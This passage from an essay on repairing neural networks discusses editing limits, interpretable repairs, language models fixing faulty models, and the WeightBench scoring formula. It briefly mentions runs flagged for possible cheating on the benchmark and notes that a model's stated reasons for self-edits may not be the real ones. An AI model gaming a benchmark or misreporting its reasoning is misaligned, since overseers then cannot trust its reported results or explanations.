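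Even a corrected version would limit only linear changes to a single matrix. It would measure how far stored values move, but a shift of 0.9 per cent changes an answer only when two answers were nearly tied. Guo notes that some sequences may exceed the limit without harm, that others may fail before reaching it, and that models trained to keep their features separate may do better.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, analyse ROME's formula over many edits. After n edits, the value of any other key k has moved by

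p(k₁, k)δ₁ + … + p(kₙ, k)δₙ

where δᵢ is the change that edit i makes to its own value and p(kᵢ, k) is the share that leaks to k. The shares are zero only if the keys are at right angles after a rescaling that evens out how common each direction is. Hu and colleagues found overlapping keys in every layer of every model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, though less overlap in larger models. They conclude that such overlap rules out perfectly lossless editing. That is too strong, because the result assumes ROME's formula. In the two-dimensional example, the edited key and the protected key overlap by 0.6, yet the projected edit leaves the protected one untouched.

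Ren and colleagues prove something different. If a model's activations typically vary by s along some direction and an edit shifts them by e, the relative change is e/s, which is huge when s is tiny. An edit that shifts activations by 0.1 changes them by 1 per cent where they normally vary by 10 and by a factor of ten where they vary by 0.01. This is true almost by definition, so the weight falls on three assumptions:

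- Activations vary very little along some directions.
- Each edit is small enough for a linear approximation.
- The main directions of variation stay in place during editing.

Ren and colleagues' measurements support the first assumption and, for single edits in many layers, the second. The third stops holding as edits accumulate, which they argue worsens the problem. The theorem also doesn't establish whether later layers use the fragile directions. As evidence that they do, Ren and colleagues report that larger distortions went with worse performance for ROME and MEMIT, though not for AlphaEdit. But over a long sequence of edits, distortion would tend to grow and performance to fall, so the two would correlate even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues call their framework "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory".

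The limits described in *EVEDIT* (2024) are logical and do not depend on a model's weights. If an edit contradicts other knowledge that the owner holds fixed, any conclusion follows from the combination. For example, an owner who edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris has to decide whether Seattle still has a famous tower. No method can make that decision from the edit alone, because the request does not define its scope.

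So the first premise holds for exact linear edits to a crowded matrix, but it has not been proved for other kinds of repair, such as patches that activate only for some inputs.

### Whether protection must be expensive

A gated patch seems to protect the rest of the model without extra work. When the gate does not fire, the output stays the same, and no data, search or proof is needed to confirm this. In a comparison by Ren and colleagues, GRACE and SCR both left the score on unrelated questions unchanged at 15.5.

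But the owner still has to test how often the gate fires wrongly, so the work has moved from protecting the model to checking the gate. Almost none of this work is needed when code can define the scope exactly, as with the energy thresholds for faint particles, but only then. Patches also add computation each time the model is used. Ren and colleagues found that storing a correction as text took the least time and changing weights took the most, while the model later ran slowest with patches that search for text and lengthen the prompt.

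The second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Protection always takes some computation, but the amount can be small, and the owner has some choice about when to do it. The hardness of verification adds little support to the premise, because it concerns the worst case over all ReLU networks, and an owner can choose a repair whose effects are easy to check.

### Whether understandable repairs are worse

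Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, state the third premise formally for classifiers. Let H be all the classifiers that a learner may choose from and H_I the interpretable ones among them. Since H_I is part of H,

lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I

However interpretability is defined, the best interpretable classifier can't be more accurate than the best classifier overall. But a learner with limited data rarely finds the best classifier in a set, and it tends to miss by more when the set is larger. Suppose the best classifier overall has an error of 5 per cent and the best interpretable one 6 per cent. If the learner misses the best by 4 points when it searches all classifiers and by 1 point when it searches only interpretable ones, its error is 9 per cent without the restriction and 7 per cent with it. Similarly, in repair,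 an unrestricted edit may memorise the reported failures, while a rule that a person can state also covers similar cases that nobody has reported.

A second objection is that ties may be common. Many different models, together called the *Rashomon set*, often have nearly the same accuracy on a dataset. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains an interpretable model. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) notes that interpretability trades off with accuracy only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) states that one sign of a large set is that many learning methods do about equally well on the same data.

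In some measurements, interpretable models were as accurate as opaque ones, or nearly so. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes interpretable vision networks that matched the accuracy of unrestricted ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of 16 classification tasks in drug research, in which the main transparent method's accuracy was on average less than 5 per cent below that of the best opaque method.

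All of this concerns accuracy, but a repair has to match one particular model. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152 that were equally accurate, and so belonged to the same Rashomon set, yet disagreed on 10.4 per cent of images. Swapping one for the other would be a poor repair. The set of faithful repairs is much smaller than the set of accurate models, which weakens the argument for finding an interpretable member.

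On the other hand, making a repair understandable is much easier than making a whole model understandable, because only the change has to make sense to a person and the original network supplies everything else. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), for example, instructs a language model to find the neurons, attention heads or circuits responsible for a failure and to justify each change with evidence. It rules out "global knobs" such as making all outputs more confident. This restriction reduces fidelity only if one of the excluded repairs would have been the most faithful, and no theorem shows that this must be the case.

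### The effort of finding an understandable repair

A theorem supports the fourth premise. Suppose a model is wrong whenever an input meets every condition in at least one of three lists, and someone wants to recover this rule from labelled examples. Dziugaite and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can always do so in polynomial time if it must return the rule in that form, unless fast randomised methods exist for every NP-complete problem. An algorithm can finish in polynomial time if it may instead return a long series of clauses joined by "and", each of the form "u or v or w". Three lists of four conditions become 64 such clauses.

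Both forms give the same answer on every input, so they are equally faithful, and the only conflict is between readability and computation. This conflict exists in principle but is narrow, because it concerns the worst case as the number of possible conditions grows and disappears when somebody already has the rule in writing, as the hospital did.

Language models now do some of the searching. Li and colleagues let Claude Opus 5.5 inspect the weights of vision models and run them at most 50 times, on a few hundred images each time. Except in an early round, Claude did not know whether a model had a fault. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty models, where a repair meant recovering at least 80 per cent of the lost performance, and no edit lowered a score by more than 0.03 points. It left all 21 sound models alone, but with so few the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 13 per cent. Claude repaired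 the model in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct and in none of the 13 where it was wrong. The repairs had short explanations, did little damage and needed few model runs, although according to the argument these three qualities should not all be at their best together.

It is less clear how much of this needed a language model. When Li and colleagues afterwards wrote a script for the known kinds of fault, it repaired 30 of 48 models, compared with Claude's 33. On five unfamiliar kinds of fault, Claude repaired all 15 models and the script repaired 4. Claude did badly when the inputs to a layer had been shuffled at random, because it had to work out the order of up to 256 channels. The AI assistant that ran the experiments was also the only judge of whether a diagnosis was correct.

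In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model repaired a damaged copy of itself. At each turn it wrote a short reason, then ran code, read internal activations or had the original and edited versions answer the same problems. This record makes the repair easier to follow, though the written reasons may not be the real ones.

*Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) gives more reason for scepticism. The researchers trained networks with 51 inputs, one of which revealed the answer during training and was pure noise afterwards. Language models had to identify that input from the weights. They succeeded in cases where a one-line statistic also worked, and failed when a legitimate input dominated the first layer. The researchers found no case in which a language model read something from trained weights that a simple statistic had missed.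 This is evidence against the need for language models, but it does not show that the conflict is necessary, because a one-line statistic takes even less computation, though faults that leave no obvious trace are a harder problem.

Sharing preparation also lowers the cost. If preparation takes P hours and serves m repairs that take c hours each, every repair costs

P/m + c

With P = 1,000 and c = 1, ten repairs take 101 hours each and a thousand take 2 hours each. An opaque method that takes 5 hours per repair needs fewer hours in total for fewer than 250 repairs and more beyond that. An owner with a single fault gains nothing unless someone else has already done the preparation, as Google did with its published autoencoders for Gemma 2.

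### WeightBench

Where the quantities do conflict, somebody has to weigh them. WeightBench, which Marasini and colleagues released in November 2026, does so with a formula. The benchmark sets language models 42 tasks in reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks, and scores each attempt by

S = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

- G is the gain, the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved.
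- D is the collateral damage, the drop in performance on other tests.
- u is the size of the edit as a share of the permitted size.
- c is the share of the computing budget that the model used to find the edit.

All four run from 0 to 1. The constant 2.23 makes a 10-point drop on other tests cost 20 per cent of the score. Suppose an edit has a gain of 0.6, collateral damage of 0.05, and uses half of each budget. The damage factor is e^(−0.1115), or 0.894, and the other two are 0.95 each, so

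S = 0.6 × 0.894 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48

On the 13 repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404, Sonnet 5.5 0.381, Haiku 5.5 0.300 and DeepSeek v4-flash 0.187. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.571, but that average leaves out four tasks on which the others mostly scored zero. Counting those four as zeros would lower it to 0.395. When the network to repair was a language model, no model came close to a fix fitted by gradient training. The scores are lower bounds, because runs that an automatic check flagged for possible cheating counted as zero and nobody had yet reviewed them.

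On another set of tasks, which mixed impossible repairs with difficult but possible ones, the three Claude models did about as well as guessing. A language model's failure to find a repair is therefore poor evidence that none exists.

Marasini and colleagues write that no factor in the formula can be traded against another and that edit size and computation only break ties, but neither claim is quite right. Because the formula is a product, a gain on one factor can make up for a loss on another, as long as the first factor has room to rise. Using both budgets in full multiplies the score by 0.81, the same penalty as 9.4 points of collateral damage. If neither edit did any damage, one with a gain of 0.5 that used almost none of either budget would score about 0.5, beating one with a gain of 0.6 that used both in full, which would score 0.486.

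The constants thus fix the relative weights of damage, edit size and computation, which do not vary by owner or fault. The formula gives no weight to running costs or delay. It measures damage as a drop in test scores, so an edit that breaks 50 answers and corrects 50 others on the same test counts as harmless.

Edit size is only a stand-in for interpretability. WeightBench takes the smaller of two figures, the share of parameters changed and the rank of the change relative to the full matrix. Claude's mistaken edit to a healthy radiotherapy network would have scored well on this measure, since it changed only two parameters. The measure can also penalise an edit that is easy to explain. In one of the faults that Li and colleagues planted, a converter had flipped image filters horizontally and vertically. Flipping them back moves eight of the nine weights in every 3 × 3 filter, which counts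 as a large edit even though the five words "turn every filter back round" describe it completely. A better measure would test whether people who read an explanation of the edit can predict which outputs change, but that requires human judges and is hard to automate.

### Choosing the weights by situation

The sensible weighting depends on who suffers from the fault, the delay and the side effects. Repairs A, B and C in the table above would suit different owners.

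Suppose attackers are making a chatbot reveal customers' records 100 times an hour, and the service handles 10,000 requests an hour. Repair C is ready after one hour and B after five. The owner can start both at once, run C for the four hours until B is ready, and then switch to B. Running C prevents 400 leaks and spoils about 240 ordinary answers (0.6 per cent of 40,000). That is worthwhile, and few people will mind that C is hard to understand, provided that tests show it stops the leaks. Time matters most at first and fidelity later, so no single set of weights would be right for the whole day.

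For a certified medical model, computing time hardly matters, because even A's eight hours are short compared with the time a hospital needs for commissioning. The harder choice is between A, with a negative flip rate of 0.5 per cent and mostly predictable side effects, and B, with a rate of 0.1 per cent but many unpredictable ones. Staff can send predictable errors to a physician, which favours A. But some errors are too dangerous to accept at any frequency, and an average would hide them. It is safer to set limits first, such as no newly missed tumours in the test set and a written account that a second expert has checked, and then compare only the repairs that meet them. If no repair does, the hospital can keep the original model and have a person review the cases it gets wrong.

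A factual error in a chatbot leaves the least room for regressions because few requests need correcting, so even a small error rate matters a great deal, as with a gate's false alarms. If one request in 10,000 asks about the fact, even B, the most faithful of the three, would spoil at least ten answers for every one it corrects. If all errors are equally serious, the owner should store the correction in a narrow patch or leave the error alone. But if the wrong fact is the dose of a medicine, correcting it may justify spoiling many answers about films.
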